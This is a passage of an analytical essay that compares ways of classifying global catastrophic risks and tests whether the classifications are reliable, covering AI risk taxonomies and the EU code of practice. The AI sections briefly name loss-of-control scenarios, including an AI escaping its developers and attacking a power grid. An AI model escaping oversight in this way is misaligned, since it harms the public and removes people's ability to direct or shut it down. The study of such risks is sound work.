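Trees work best when the analyst can separate the events. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024), a study led by Trond Undheim, looked instead at the combined effects of multiple catastrophes. It projected 19 indicators, including world output and trade, to 2075 under five scenarios: a world war, a climate disaster, runaway AI, escaped synthetic organisms, and a boom that ends in collapse. In these projections, the world generally recovered from a single catastrophe within 25 years, but after several close together around 2050,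 it showed no sign of recovery by 2075.

The number of catastrophes needed for severe effects depends on how they interact. When two events together did twice the damage of one, severe effects began at five to seven events. With what the study calls a modest interaction effect, three to five were enough to put humanity on a path towards extinction through economic decline alone.

A hypothetical example shows why this assumption matters. Five successive shocks that each cut remaining output by 10% leave 59% of the original. If the first shock cuts output by 10% and each later percentage cut is 1.3 times the one before, 36% is left.

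The study is weak evidence for any particular threshold. For combined crises, Undheim assumed that growth would turn negative and barely rebound before 2075, so the lack of recovery partly reflects that assumption. The scenario that includes every catastrophe multiplies the damage by a further 1.1 to 1.3. The model leaves out deaths and does not follow any scenario to extinction. The study also does not estimate how likely the catastrophes are, so its result only describes what might happen if they coincided.

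In the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model*, Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) divided the world into 11 systems, such as energy, food and world order, and gave each three to five possible states in 2040. They then made more than 1,800 judgements about whether a state of one system would promote or inhibit a state of another, on a scale from −3 to 3. For example, they judged that widespread state failure would promote international fragmentation, and scored this effect 3.

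The states can combine in 4.05 million ways. A combination is stable if each system is already in the state that the others most favour. Only 11 combinations passed this test. The model then moved the unstable combinations step by step towards a stable one:

| Group of stable futures | Number | Combinations that end there |
|---|---|---|
| "Illiberal Decline", with poverty, inequality and violence | 9 | About 3 million |
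| "Mad Max", a general collapse | 1 | About 540,000 |
| "Hope", with strong democracy and better technology | 1 | About 11,000 |

About three quarters of the combinations lead to Illiberal Decline, but this does not make that outcome 75% likely. The count gives equal weight to all 4.05 million starting points, although the world is near only a few of them. Splitting one state into two would also change the counts.

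Another problem is that the calculation adds the scores as if they measured how strong each influence is, although a 3 means only that the team was very confident about the influence. Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect errors in their judgements to be mostly unbiased and to cancel out. That is less likely if the errors have a shared cause, which is possible here because one team made all the judgements. The team plans to publish the full matrix with reasons for every score, so that others can enter their own scores. For now, the model is more useful for finding conditions that could keep one another in place than for estimating how likely those conditions are.

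### When to stop at a range or a ranking

Uncertainty is deep when experts cannot agree on the right model or on the numbers to put into it. Point estimates can then mislead, because people tend to repeat the number and forget the range. For example, a constant risk of 2% a year means an 87% chance of war over a century, but the ends of Barrett and colleagues' range give 2% and more than 99%. The National Academies wrote in 2024 that a reliable analysis needs a description of the pathways to disaster that is, in principle, complete, but nobody can know whether such a description is complete for new technologies.

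The case for giving numbers anyway is that people have to act. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and people have only rough, contested probabilities to compare them with. NASA's history shows the danger of giving up on numbers. Early in the Apollo programme, an analysis gave a Moon mission an unacceptably low chance of success. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, this discouraged NASA from further such calculations until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

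The case for using numbers is stronger, provided they are no more precise than the decision requires. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of a war that would do $100 trillion of damage. The precaution is worth the money if the yearly risk of war is above 0.002%. Barrett and colleagues' main range lies entirely above that threshold, so a government could decide without knowing whether the risk is nearer 0.02% or 7%.

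How far to go depends on the evidence:

- **A single estimate with a range** is reasonable when most steps have a record, as with the failure rate of a sensor. The National Academies suggest that narrow questions of this kind may be more useful to decision makers than the overall risk of war.
- **A range alone** is better when an important step has never happened. One method is to start with limits that are obviously too low and too high, and move them inwards until neither is easy to rule out.
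- **A ranking** is enough when the options keep the same order under every reasonable set of assumptions.
- **A written scenario without a probability** is best when almost nothing is known about the likelihood or the effects. The National Academies cite similar advice to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

A ranking can be reliable even when the probabilities behind it are not. Barrett and colleagues compared two precautions that the United States and Russia could both take. The figures are median yearly probabilities of war:

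| Precaution | If leaders might launch in calm periods | If they would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Keep forces at lowered alert half of the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Moving the submarines does more good in both columns, although the risks themselves differ by a factor of three to ten. The same doubtful inputs affect every row, so they distort the ranking less than they distort the figures. The ranking applies only to these versions of the precautions. Keeping forces at lowered alert for more than half the time could reverse it.

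## How researchers, governments and AI regulators use such taxonomies

A classification can guide decisions even when nobody trusts the probability estimates. Researchers use taxonomies of catastrophe to look for neglected topics, governments use them to decide what to prepare for, and regulators use them to tell AI companies what to check. Most of these taxonomies group risks by source, at least to begin with. It is often hard to tell whether the categories changed anyone's actions unless a plan or rule tied an action to a category.

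### Finding neglected risks

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for emerging problems. In a 2024 scan by Dal Prá and colleagues, 32 scientists submitted 96 global issues they thought were getting too little attention, then cut the list to 15. *What could go wrong?* by Florian Jehn, who took part, describes the result.

Several of the 15 entries describe a mechanism rather than a source. One is the destruction of a key trade hub, which could set off export bans and conflicts over resources. In a list sorted by source, it would have to go under war, earthquakes or cyberattacks, and might be missed. Another is a feedback loop in which environmental damage pushes people towards authoritarian politics, and that makes the damage harder to repair.

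The results of a scan like this depend on who takes part. It can also count one worry twice. For example, the 15 include both a general decline in reliable information and a collapse of truth caused by AI. Tähtinen and colleagues did a broader search in 2024, using 1,714 documents and 54 interviews to list 153 possible crises in six groups, such as political, economic and environmental. But their list includes poor access to broadband alongside uncontrolled AI, so it is less useful for finding dangers to humanity as a whole. Jehn does not report any decision that changed because of either list.

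Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, looked for gaps in the research. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, and found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic risk or existential risk. They used software to cluster documents that cite the same works, then removed irrelevant clusters, such as papers about the "existential risk" an illness poses to one patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters for the review.

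The field grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI, and nearly as many focus on climate change. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own. Asteroids and ecological collapse are largely missing, and no document examines war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications.

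The United Nations has almost the opposite bias. In a 2020 study, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched its digital library and found that nuclear war accounted for 69% of the explicit mentions of existential threats, while AI and supervolcanoes hardly appeared.

Some of the gaps that Jehn and colleagues found come from their search method, which finds only work that uses one of the two terms. Scientists were studying nuclear winter long before those terms caught on, so the famine estimates by Xia and colleagues are not in the dataset. Much technical research on AI safety appears on online forums, which the catalogue does not cover, so AI's true share may be even larger. Ecological collapse also has a large research community elsewhere, although Jehn and colleagues still find it surprisingly neglected as a global catastrophic risk. A missing cluster is therefore a reason to check whether anyone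 is working on the subject elsewhere.

The food security cluster is a good example of research organised by mechanism. Since it began in 2015, its researchers have coined two terms that each cover several hazards. An "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario" is any event that darkens the sky, such as a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. A "global catastrophic infrastructure loss" is any event that disables electrical grids worldwide, such as a large solar storm. These categories shape what researchers study, such as foods that need little sunlight. But the work began three years before Avin and colleagues published their table showing the same shared pathway, so their taxonomy cannot have prompted it.

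### Setting public priorities

#### The United Nations briefing

The International Science Council and the UN disaster risk office had listed 302 hazards, sorted mainly by source into eight types, such as geological, biological and technological. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts which of these hazards could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. They used 254 responses, two expert consultations and a literature review that Sundaram and Mani (2025) later published.

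They selected the ten hazards on which the experts agreed most:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- infrastructure disruption
- failures and attacks involving internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

All 26 people who gave an opinion on armed conflict thought it could escalate, so its agreement score was 100%. On flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no, which gave a score of 49%. Stauffer and colleagues excluded hazards with fewer than five responses, but a hazard with five votes in favour and none against would still have scored 100%.

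Agreement is also a poor measure of severity. Algal blooms can poison seafood and kill farmed fish, but the briefing doesn't explain how they would kill 10% of humanity. The original list also omitted climate change and AI. Respondents pointed out both omissions, and Stauffer and colleagues discuss them separately.

The briefing then moves from sources towards mechanisms by listing ten features that dangerous hazards tend to share. It illustrates each with a past event that exposed a weakness in government. The last column of the table below compares the features with the parts of a mechanism analysis.

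| Shared feature | Past event | What the feature describes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth and self-propagation | Ebola in West Africa, 2014–16 | Feedback loop |
| Global reach | COVID-19 | Scale of the harm |
| Severe, rapid cascading impacts | Fukushima, 2011 | Spread |
| Irreversible change in society and the economy | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Failed recovery |
| Overwhelmed response and recovery capacity | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Failed response |
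| Loss of trust and cooperation | Cold War | Failed response |
| Uncertainty and complexity | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | Limits of knowledge |
| Responsibility shared between governments | European migrant crisis, 2015–16 | Who has to act |
| Technological origins | H5N1 influenza experiments, 2011 | Source |
| New hazards created by development | Chernobyl, 1986 | Source |

Of the ten features, only exponential growth matches one of the five mechanism classes, and few hazards have all ten. A volcanic eruption, for example, neither copies itself nor comes from technology. Looking for shared features still changed what Stauffer and colleagues recommend. They advise finding "circuit-breaker" actions that stop a disaster from growing, which could help with hazards that are not on any list yet. They also suggest that their findings could inform an update of the UN's hazard profiles,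 but this isn't evidence that the classification has changed a decision.

#### The American assessment

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring the Department of Homeland Security to organise an expert study of the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). RAND carried out the study, and *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues 2024) sorted the risks by source: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes.

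Sorting risks by source allowed researchers to compare trends. They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant, but found that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been increasing and would probably increase further over the next decade. The comparison helps set priorities by directing attention to the dangers that people are making worse.

The categories are less helpful for choosing precautions. For example, natural and engineered pandemics share one category, although checking orders for genetic material would help only against engineered ones. A mechanism-based assessment would have considered their origins separately, but grouped them together when planning vaccines and hospital care.

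RAND recommended a federal research programme, more international dialogue, and plans for risks where the evidence is good enough to support them. In the 2022 law, Congress had already required the government to write a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe and to test it in an exercise. These requirements predate the assessment, so they are not evidence that its six categories had any influence.

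#### National risk registers

Many governments also keep a register of the emergencies their country might face. *What could go wrong?* compares five of these registers. Switzerland's covers the widest range of global risks, and Britain's covers most of those risks but not asteroids. The Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada cover fewer, though all five registers include pandemics and climate change.

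The 2025 edition of Britain's National Risk Register groups nearly 90 risks into nine themes, which are mostly sources of risk, such as terrorism, cyber threats and natural hazards. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Any scenario with more than 1,000 deaths gets the highest score for deaths, so the pandemic scenario in the 2023 edition, with up to 840,000 deaths, gets the same score as a disaster that kills 1,001 people. Jehn and colleagues cite this kind of compression as one reason governments overlook global catastrophes. They also point out that most agencies deal with specific hazards, so no one is responsible for catastrophes as a group.

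Britain's experience with COVID-19 suggests that the categories in a risk register can affect decisions, sometimes for the worse. The 2017 edition of the country's register had separate entries for pandemic influenza, with an estimated 20,000 to 750,000 deaths, and for other new infectious diseases, with an estimated maximum of 100. Officials planned mainly for influenza. They assumed that nobody could stop it from spreading, so they prepared to cope with the sick rather than to carry out mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine.

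The UK's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It had planned for influenza, but COVID-19 was a new disease that spread on the same scale. Sorting diseases by how they spread, for example by whether people are infectious before they feel ill, might have exposed this gap in planning. But the inquiry found other failures, including a strategy that officials had not updated since 2011, so better categories alone might not have been enough. By 2023 the national risk register had replaced its entry for pandemic influenza with one for pandemics in general.

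### Sorting AI risks

Taxonomies of AI risk differ mainly in what they sort risks by first. In 2020 Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger started with how capable the system was. They defined narrow AI as unable to improve itself, young AI as able to do so, and mature AI as having improved itself for so long that its abilities are vastly superhuman. They also recorded whether the danger came from humans, AI, several agents or no agent.

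Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger divided AI development into three levels, narrow, young and mature, where young AI has begun to improve itself. They argued that different catastrophes dominate at each level, so safety measures have to change as AI develops. That is still sensible, but the boundary between narrow and young AI has blurred now that AI systems do part of the research on their successors. A developer that uses AI this way could not tell from the three levels which precautions to take.

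*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events that kill all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended the killing. Its five categories are unintentional events and those intended by states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first that applies in this order.

Critch and Tsimerman borrow a rule from criminal law, under which an event counts as intentional if someone meant to kill some people, even if nearly everyone dies. In one of their stories, governments program fleets of drones to strike back automatically when a rival crosses a border. Each counterattack provokes another, and leaders find it hard to reverse the process. Under the rule, this counts as intentional killing by states. Under the five mechanism classes, it is a feedback loop that becomes a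 control problem. The intent label is better for assigning blame, while the mechanism label is better for deciding what to change in the drones.

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their stories to answer people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask "But how?", and they deliberately leave out solutions. *TASRA* (2023), an earlier taxonomy by Critch and Stuart Russell, sorts societal risks by whose actions cause them, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. It sets a more practical standard for a useful taxonomy, which should preferably reveal new risks or ways to improve safety.

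#### Dimensions and pathways

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin, comes closest to that standard. It describes six AI risks by asking seven questions:

- Does anyone intend the harm?
- Does the AI succeed at something dangerous, or fail at something useful?
- Does the harm come from humans, AI or both?
- Does it involve one agent or several interacting ones?
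- Is the causal path linear, or does it involve feedback loops and cascades?
- Does the harm stay with those involved or spill over to others?
- Is it a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect?

Cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are classified in nearly the same way, so some precautions suit both, such as checking who is using a model. But their pathways differ. A cyberattack can happen entirely online, while someone who uses AI to design a pathogen still has to produce and release it, and public health measures can then limit the outbreak.

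The pathways also affect when to intervene. Chin puts most precautions against a sudden loss of control early, before developers build a system that is too capable, and most precautions against a gradual loss of control late, because that process starts with useful AI that people want. Each pathway is one example of how the risk might unfold, and none comes with a probability estimate.

#### The MIT repository

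*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of such classifications, lists 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Many frameworks describe the same danger, so there are fewer separate threats than entries. A category with many entries is written about often, but it is not necessarily the most dangerous.

The repository sorts every entry twice. One taxonomy has seven subject domains, such as misinformation and malicious actors, with 24 subdomains. The other, called the causal taxonomy, has three parts, which MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines as follows:

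- Entity records whether the risk comes from a decision or action by a human or by an AI system.
- Intent records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal.
- Timing records whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

Each part also has an "other" category for unclear cases. Timing has become harder to classify because companies now use some powerful models internally for months without releasing them. If such a model caused harm inside the company, one analyst might call the risk pre-deployment and another might call it post-deployment.

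The table applies these schemes to two scenarios. Some of the labels are a matter of judgement.

| Scheme | Terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills almost everyone | People gradually lose influence over economies and states to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Narrow AI, human agency | Any level, many agents |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Intentional, by individuals | Unintentional, if almost everyone dies |
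| Chin | Intentional, single agent, linear | Unintentional, several agents, non-linear |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Other, unintentional, post-deployment |
| Five mechanism classes | Feedback loop, as the virus spreads | Control problem, once people want to reverse the process and cannot |

Despite its name, the MIT causal taxonomy does not record the sequence of events that leads to harm. A terrorist's virus and a financial scam would receive the same three codes. The domain taxonomy separates them, but by subject rather than mechanism.

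The repository is more useful for finding gaps in regulation. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026), produced with CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classifies more than 1,000 governance documents by risk, industry and stage of development. A regulator could use it to find risks that few laws mention, though a law that mentions a risk does not necessarily reduce it. The MIT team has also asked experts how severe the harm from different AI risks might be (*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Both projects could inform decisions, but neither is evidence that any decision has changed.

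### How the EU asks developers to model pathways

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. These developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms that the most advanced capabilities could cause. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

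Companies that follow the code's safety chapter must always examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other risks. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios and then model how the harm could come about. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* quotes the code's description of this as "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise".

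The code therefore begins with a short list of risks, and developers are asked to identify mechanisms within each one. The list includes both a kind of attack, cyber offence, and a mechanism, loss of control, which the code defines as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An AI system that escaped its developers and attacked a power grid would belong under both. This overlap does little harm because the developer has to examine both risks anyway.

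The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them with fines. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

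The list affects what signatories have to examine, though leading developers were already testing for dangerous biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities under their own safety frameworks. Manipulation is the more significant addition, since OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework's main risk categories in April 2025, three months before the code came out.

A category in a company framework has also clearly affected a release. OpenAI delayed Astra over whether the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in the company's framework. That level is a capability threshold, so the delay is not evidence that modelling a pathway influenced the decision. Evidence about pathways will be harder to get because, under the code, companies send their risk models to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders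 may therefore never learn which scenario led to which precaution.

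## Testing whether a taxonomy is any good

A taxonomy can end up in a law or a risk register without anyone having tested it. Five checks would find most of its faults:

- Coverage: does every known scenario have a place?
- Overlap: how often does a scenario fit more than one class?
- Agreement: do people working separately choose the same class?
- Difference to action: does anyone choose different precautions because of the classes?
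- Discovery: do the classes help people think of risks that nobody has listed?

The first three are close to standard practice. The requirements in Open Risk Manual's *Risk Taxonomy*, a wiki page for risk managers, include full coverage, exactly one type for each risk, and consistent results over time. But a taxonomy could meet all of these and still be useless. For example, sorting catastrophes by the first letter of their names would cover everything without overlap, and any two people would agree on the result.

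### Coverage and overlap

To check a taxonomy's coverage, an analyst should use it to classify a list of scenarios that somebody else compiled. A list the designers used to build the classes is a weak test, because they will have adjusted the classes to fit it. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020), in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, checked a search for research on existential risk in a similar way. They compared their results with an older bibliography and added keywords to find what they had missed. Because they used that bibliography to improve the search, they would need a different one to measure the remaining gaps.

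Any taxonomy can nominally cover every risk by including a class called "other", so the size of that class matters. In the MIT repository's causal taxonomy, Slattery and colleagues put 21% of the coded risks under "other" because the source was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI.

The eight scenarios of Avin and colleagues are a fair test of the five mechanism classes. Natural and engineered pandemics spread through feedback loops, the sudden end of geoengineering is a lethal combination, and ecosystem collapse can involve a loop or a small trigger. The class for a nuclear war depends on how it starts. But asteroid impacts and super-eruptions do most of their damage through ordinary physical cause and effect, which no class covers. The classes also don't cover weaponised AI that works exactly as its owners intend. They therefore miss the most important link in three of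 the eight scenarios. The simplest fix is to let analysts write "direct effect" or "deliberate act" where no class applies, and to count how often they do.

To check whether classes overlap, an analyst applies every class's test to every scenario and counts the scenarios that pass more than one. The result depends on whether the analyst classifies whole scenarios or the individual links within them. The false-alarm war as a whole belongs to all five classes if the end state is a global catastrophe. But that war and Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario contain 17 links in total, and only one of those links belongs to two classes.

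Overlap between classes does the most harm when people have to compare them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used the MIT repository's 24 subdomains because the experts needed clearly distinct risks to rate. It described the subdomains as mutually exclusive, but Slattery and colleagues, who created them, write that some risks span several domains. For example, an expert who fears AI-designed weapons could rate both weapon development and dangerous capabilities highly, so the ratings would count the same worry twice.

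### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two people label the same 50 scenarios from written definitions, without consulting each other, and agree on 35. Their raw agreement is 70%, but some of it would happen by luck. To estimate how much, take each class, multiply the share of scenarios that one coder put there by the share that the other did, and add up the results. If chance agreement is 25%, the usual corrected measure, Cohen's kappa, is:

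κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

The coders achieved 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. This does not mean that 60% of the labels are correct, because two people can make the same mistake.

A kappa of 0.60 is middling. *SoK* (2026), which develops a taxonomy of influences on how organisations respond to cyberattacks, required at least 0.61, and many researchers want 0.80. With 50 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.77, and estimating kappa to within 0.1 would take about 140 scenarios.

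To find where the definitions fail, the analyst sets out one coder's labels against the other's. These invented counts are consistent with the example:

| Coder A's label | B: combination | B: loop | B: trigger | B: error | B: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal combination | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback loop | 0 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small trigger | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
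| Control problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The diagonal shows the scenarios that the coders classified the same way. Of the 15 disagreements, nine are between technical error and control problem. Treating those two as a single class would raise kappa to 0.81, while merging lethal combination with small trigger would raise it only to 0.70. Merging classes helps locate the source of disagreement, but it isn't necessarily the solution. Technical errors and control problems are worth keeping apart because they call for different precautions, such as a better sensor for the former and a means of recalling missiles for the latter.

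The direction of the disagreements also helps to explain them. If coder A had chosen technical error in all nine cases, the cause would probably be a difference in the coders' habits. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which one rater marked some questions as not applicable far more often than the other. The disagreements in the table go in both directions, which suggests that the boundary itself is unclear.

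High agreement between coders can be misleading when a class is rare. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two coders agreed on 97.7% of 300 items for one category, almost always because both had left it out. Only one item received the label from both, and kappa was 0.21. The table has the same weakness, since each coder found only four lethal combinations and five small triggers.

Once the coders have discussed the disputed cases, the designers can rewrite the definitions and test them on new scenarios with new coders. In *SoK*, kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.53 and then 0.72 over the revisions. Some disagreement between coders will remain. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because people bring different experiences to the task.

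### Has anyone tested a catastrophic-risk taxonomy?

No published study appears to have measured, for any of the schemes compared earlier, whether independent coders put the same catastrophic scenarios into the same mechanism classes. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally validated their taxonomies either, and they call for a test with coders from outside their team.

The closest thing to such a test is a study by Shackelford and colleagues, in which 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts. They judged whether each publication was relevant to existential risk and to particular classes of it, such as artificial intelligence or biotechnology, and the researchers compared levels of agreement across the classes. The measure of agreement is 100% when everyone agrees and 50% when opinion is evenly split, and it doesn't correct for chance. Deciding whether a paper is about biotechnology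 is also easier than deciding what makes a scenario deadly.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 AI incidents involving children and measured agreement on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed, so the paper treats its findings about failures as provisional.

Mechanism classes will probably have the same difficulty, and it may be greatest for control problems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a definition of AI loss of control that policymakers could use and found that existing definitions covered different outcomes. Definitions from aviation, defence and nuclear safety did not resolve the differences. The four conditions of the narrower test should help, but nobody has had independent coders apply them.

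### Do the classes change decisions or reveal new risks?

Categories can change priorities by accident. Morgan, Florig and colleagues point out in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (2000) that any practical ranking has to group hazards, and that the grouping involves value choices which can affect the result. Suppose nuclear war has a yearly probability of 0.08%, engineered pandemics 0.05% and natural pandemics 0.04%. Nuclear war ranks first if the two kinds of pandemic are listed separately, but pandemics rank first with 0.09% if they share a category, although no risk has changed. Konisky studied projects that ranked risks to human health and likewise found that differences in their design had a profound effect on the rankings.

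Morgan and colleagues suggest first grouping risks by initiating event, or by what enters the environment, and then modifying the categories by borrowing from several schemes. They also think it would be useful to rank the risks again under different categories, though they doubt that agencies have the resources or patience and think other groups might do it instead. A risk that ranks near the top under several groupings is less likely to be there as an artefact of the categories chosen.

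An experiment could test whether mechanism classes improve decisions. Three teams would each divide the same budget among precautions for the same scenarios. The first team would get a list sorted by source, the second would get each scenario written out event by event, and the third would get the events with their mechanism classes. If only the first team chose differently, the difference would be due to writing out the events, and the classes would have added nothing. This could be true of the five classes. In the false-alarm war, for example, an analyst might see from the events alone that taking missiles off alert would prevent more wars than better sensors would.

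A similar experiment could test whether the classes help people discover risks. The organisers would remove some known risks from a list, then ask one team to find them using the classes and another to find them without. They should count useless suggestions as well as hits. The UN's 302 hazards form 45,451 possible pairs, so "look for lethal combinations" is too broad an instruction. Asking which hazards share a cause or weaken the same defence would narrow the search.

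For feedback loops, a better question is what limits the growth of a harm and what could remove that limit. Mirror bacteria fit this question well, but only in hindsight, so they are weak evidence that asking it would have led anyone to them. Turchin's chart also offers little evidence that a taxonomy helps people discover risks. One commenter noticed that the chart had no category for voluntary extinction, but they drew on their own knowledge rather than on an empty cell in the chart.

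### Tags or exclusive classes?

The five classes describe different properties of a risk. A lethal combination describes the structure of the causes, a feedback loop describes how a harm changes over time, a small trigger describes relative size, a technical error describes an origin, and a control problem describes a missing ability. A faulty chip can be both a technical error and a small trigger, so anyone who must assign it to one class has to leave out accurate information.

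With tags, the coder answers yes or no to each class's test and can apply several labels to a link. Agreement can still be measured by calculating a separate kappa for each label, as *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) did because its codes were not all mutually exclusive. Its scores ranged from 0 to 1, and both extremes came from codes that appeared three times or fewer.

Another measure is the Jaccard index, the number of tags that both coders chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder picks technical error and small trigger, and the other picks technical error and control problem, the index is one third. The index does not correct for agreement by chance. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports an average of 0.71 for three people tagging five AI security incidents.

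Exclusive classes are practical because their counts sum to the total number of risks, they fit a register with one field, and they make the analyst decide what matters most. Tags are so easy to add that a cautious analyst might label nearly every risk a feedback loop, and the label would then no longer help tell risks apart.

Tags are still better for analysis, because the five classes are based on different questions. The MIT causal taxonomy is a model for applying tags consistently, because each of its three questions has exactly one answer. Coders using the five classes could record "yes", "no" or "unclear" for every test on every link, and apply the main-class rule only where a register needs a single label. This would keep disagreements about what happens in a scenario separate from disagreements about which part matters most.

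### Arbitrary numbers and mixed outcomes

When a commenter asked Turchin how he had arrived at the probabilities on his chart, he replied that the digits were "more or less arbitrary". He had chosen them to show that the risks were high and growing, with a total of around 50%, in line with other writers' estimates. The individual figures cannot be evidence for the total, because he started from it.

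The chart's numbers are less reliable because it mixes extinction with collapse. It was meant to show only extinction risks, but one of the estimates Turchin cited, Martin Rees's total of 50% for a century, also covers collapse, according to *Democratising Risk*.

Neither fault ruins the grouping by mechanism, because someone could delete every number, write an end state beside each entry and keep the rest. Turchin defended the numbers by saying that probabilities of extinction can show only the relative weight of different scenarios, since nobody would be left to observe the event, but he still needed reasons for the relative weights. The chart also graded risks as main, possible or hypothetical, and those words would have conveyed his judgement without false precision.

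### Whose values decide what is existential?

The 2021 version of *Democratising Risk* lists "arbitrary categorisations of risk" among the faults of the field. Cremer and Kemp's deeper objection is that the usual definitions depend on lost value or potential, about which people disagree. Under Bostrom's approach, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, though many people would find it acceptable.

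Cremer and Kemp add that the definitions do not specify how much potential humanity must lose, or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, so an assessment is hard to replicate. They would separate research into what causes catastrophe or extinction from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society, so the research could go ahead without settling the ethical questions.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives reasons not to define existential catastrophe as extinction alone. That definition would leave out permanent dictatorships. It also would not avoid the dispute about values, because people who give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness may not think extinction is bad. Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. This would include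 a dictatorship with only a 1% chance of ending, even though a good future would still be possible.

The mechanism classes mostly don't depend on how this dispute is settled. For example, whether high prices lead to export bans does not depend on anyone's view of extinction. An analyst can therefore use end states that need no moral theory, such as the death of 10% of humanity, and list dystopias separately with the value judgement stated. But what counts as a technical error depends on what the designers intended, and what counts as a control problem depends on who is responsible for the system. A surveillance network that works perfectly for a dictator is neither a technical error nor a control problem, no matter how much the citizens want to stop it.

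### Could the search itself be dangerous?

A taxonomy that did well on the discovery check would, by design, produce new ideas for killing everyone. This creates an information hazard, the risk that true information will cause harm as it spreads. Turchin had offered prizes for improving an earlier map of ways to prevent catastrophe, but he offered none for additions to the map of risks because he did not want to encourage too much creativity. He asked readers to send dangerous ideas privately, and to reveal only that an idea existed if even mentioning it would raise the risk.

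These are sensible precautions, but secrecy has drawbacks. People can't prepare a defence against an idea if they know only that it exists, and private messages leave one person to judge how dangerous each idea is. Whether to publish depends largely on whether defenders could act before attackers. Katarzyna Adamala and her colleagues warned publicly about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them, when scientists still had time to change course. A method that someone could use this year, and that nobody could yet stop, should go only to people able to develop a defence.

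Mechanism classes can help an analyst disclose part of a risk by describing which natural limit would fail to contain the harm, without explaining how to cause the harm. Anyone running the discovery check should use known risks as the hidden ones and decide beforehand who will see the results.

Cremer and Kemp warn of a different danger, that governments will use fear of extinction to justify emergency powers. They cite a study which found that natural disasters killed more people where governments had more of these powers, even after accounting for the disasters' severity. A published list could therefore do harm even if it contains no usable recipe, especially if it names terrifying risks without specifying precautions.
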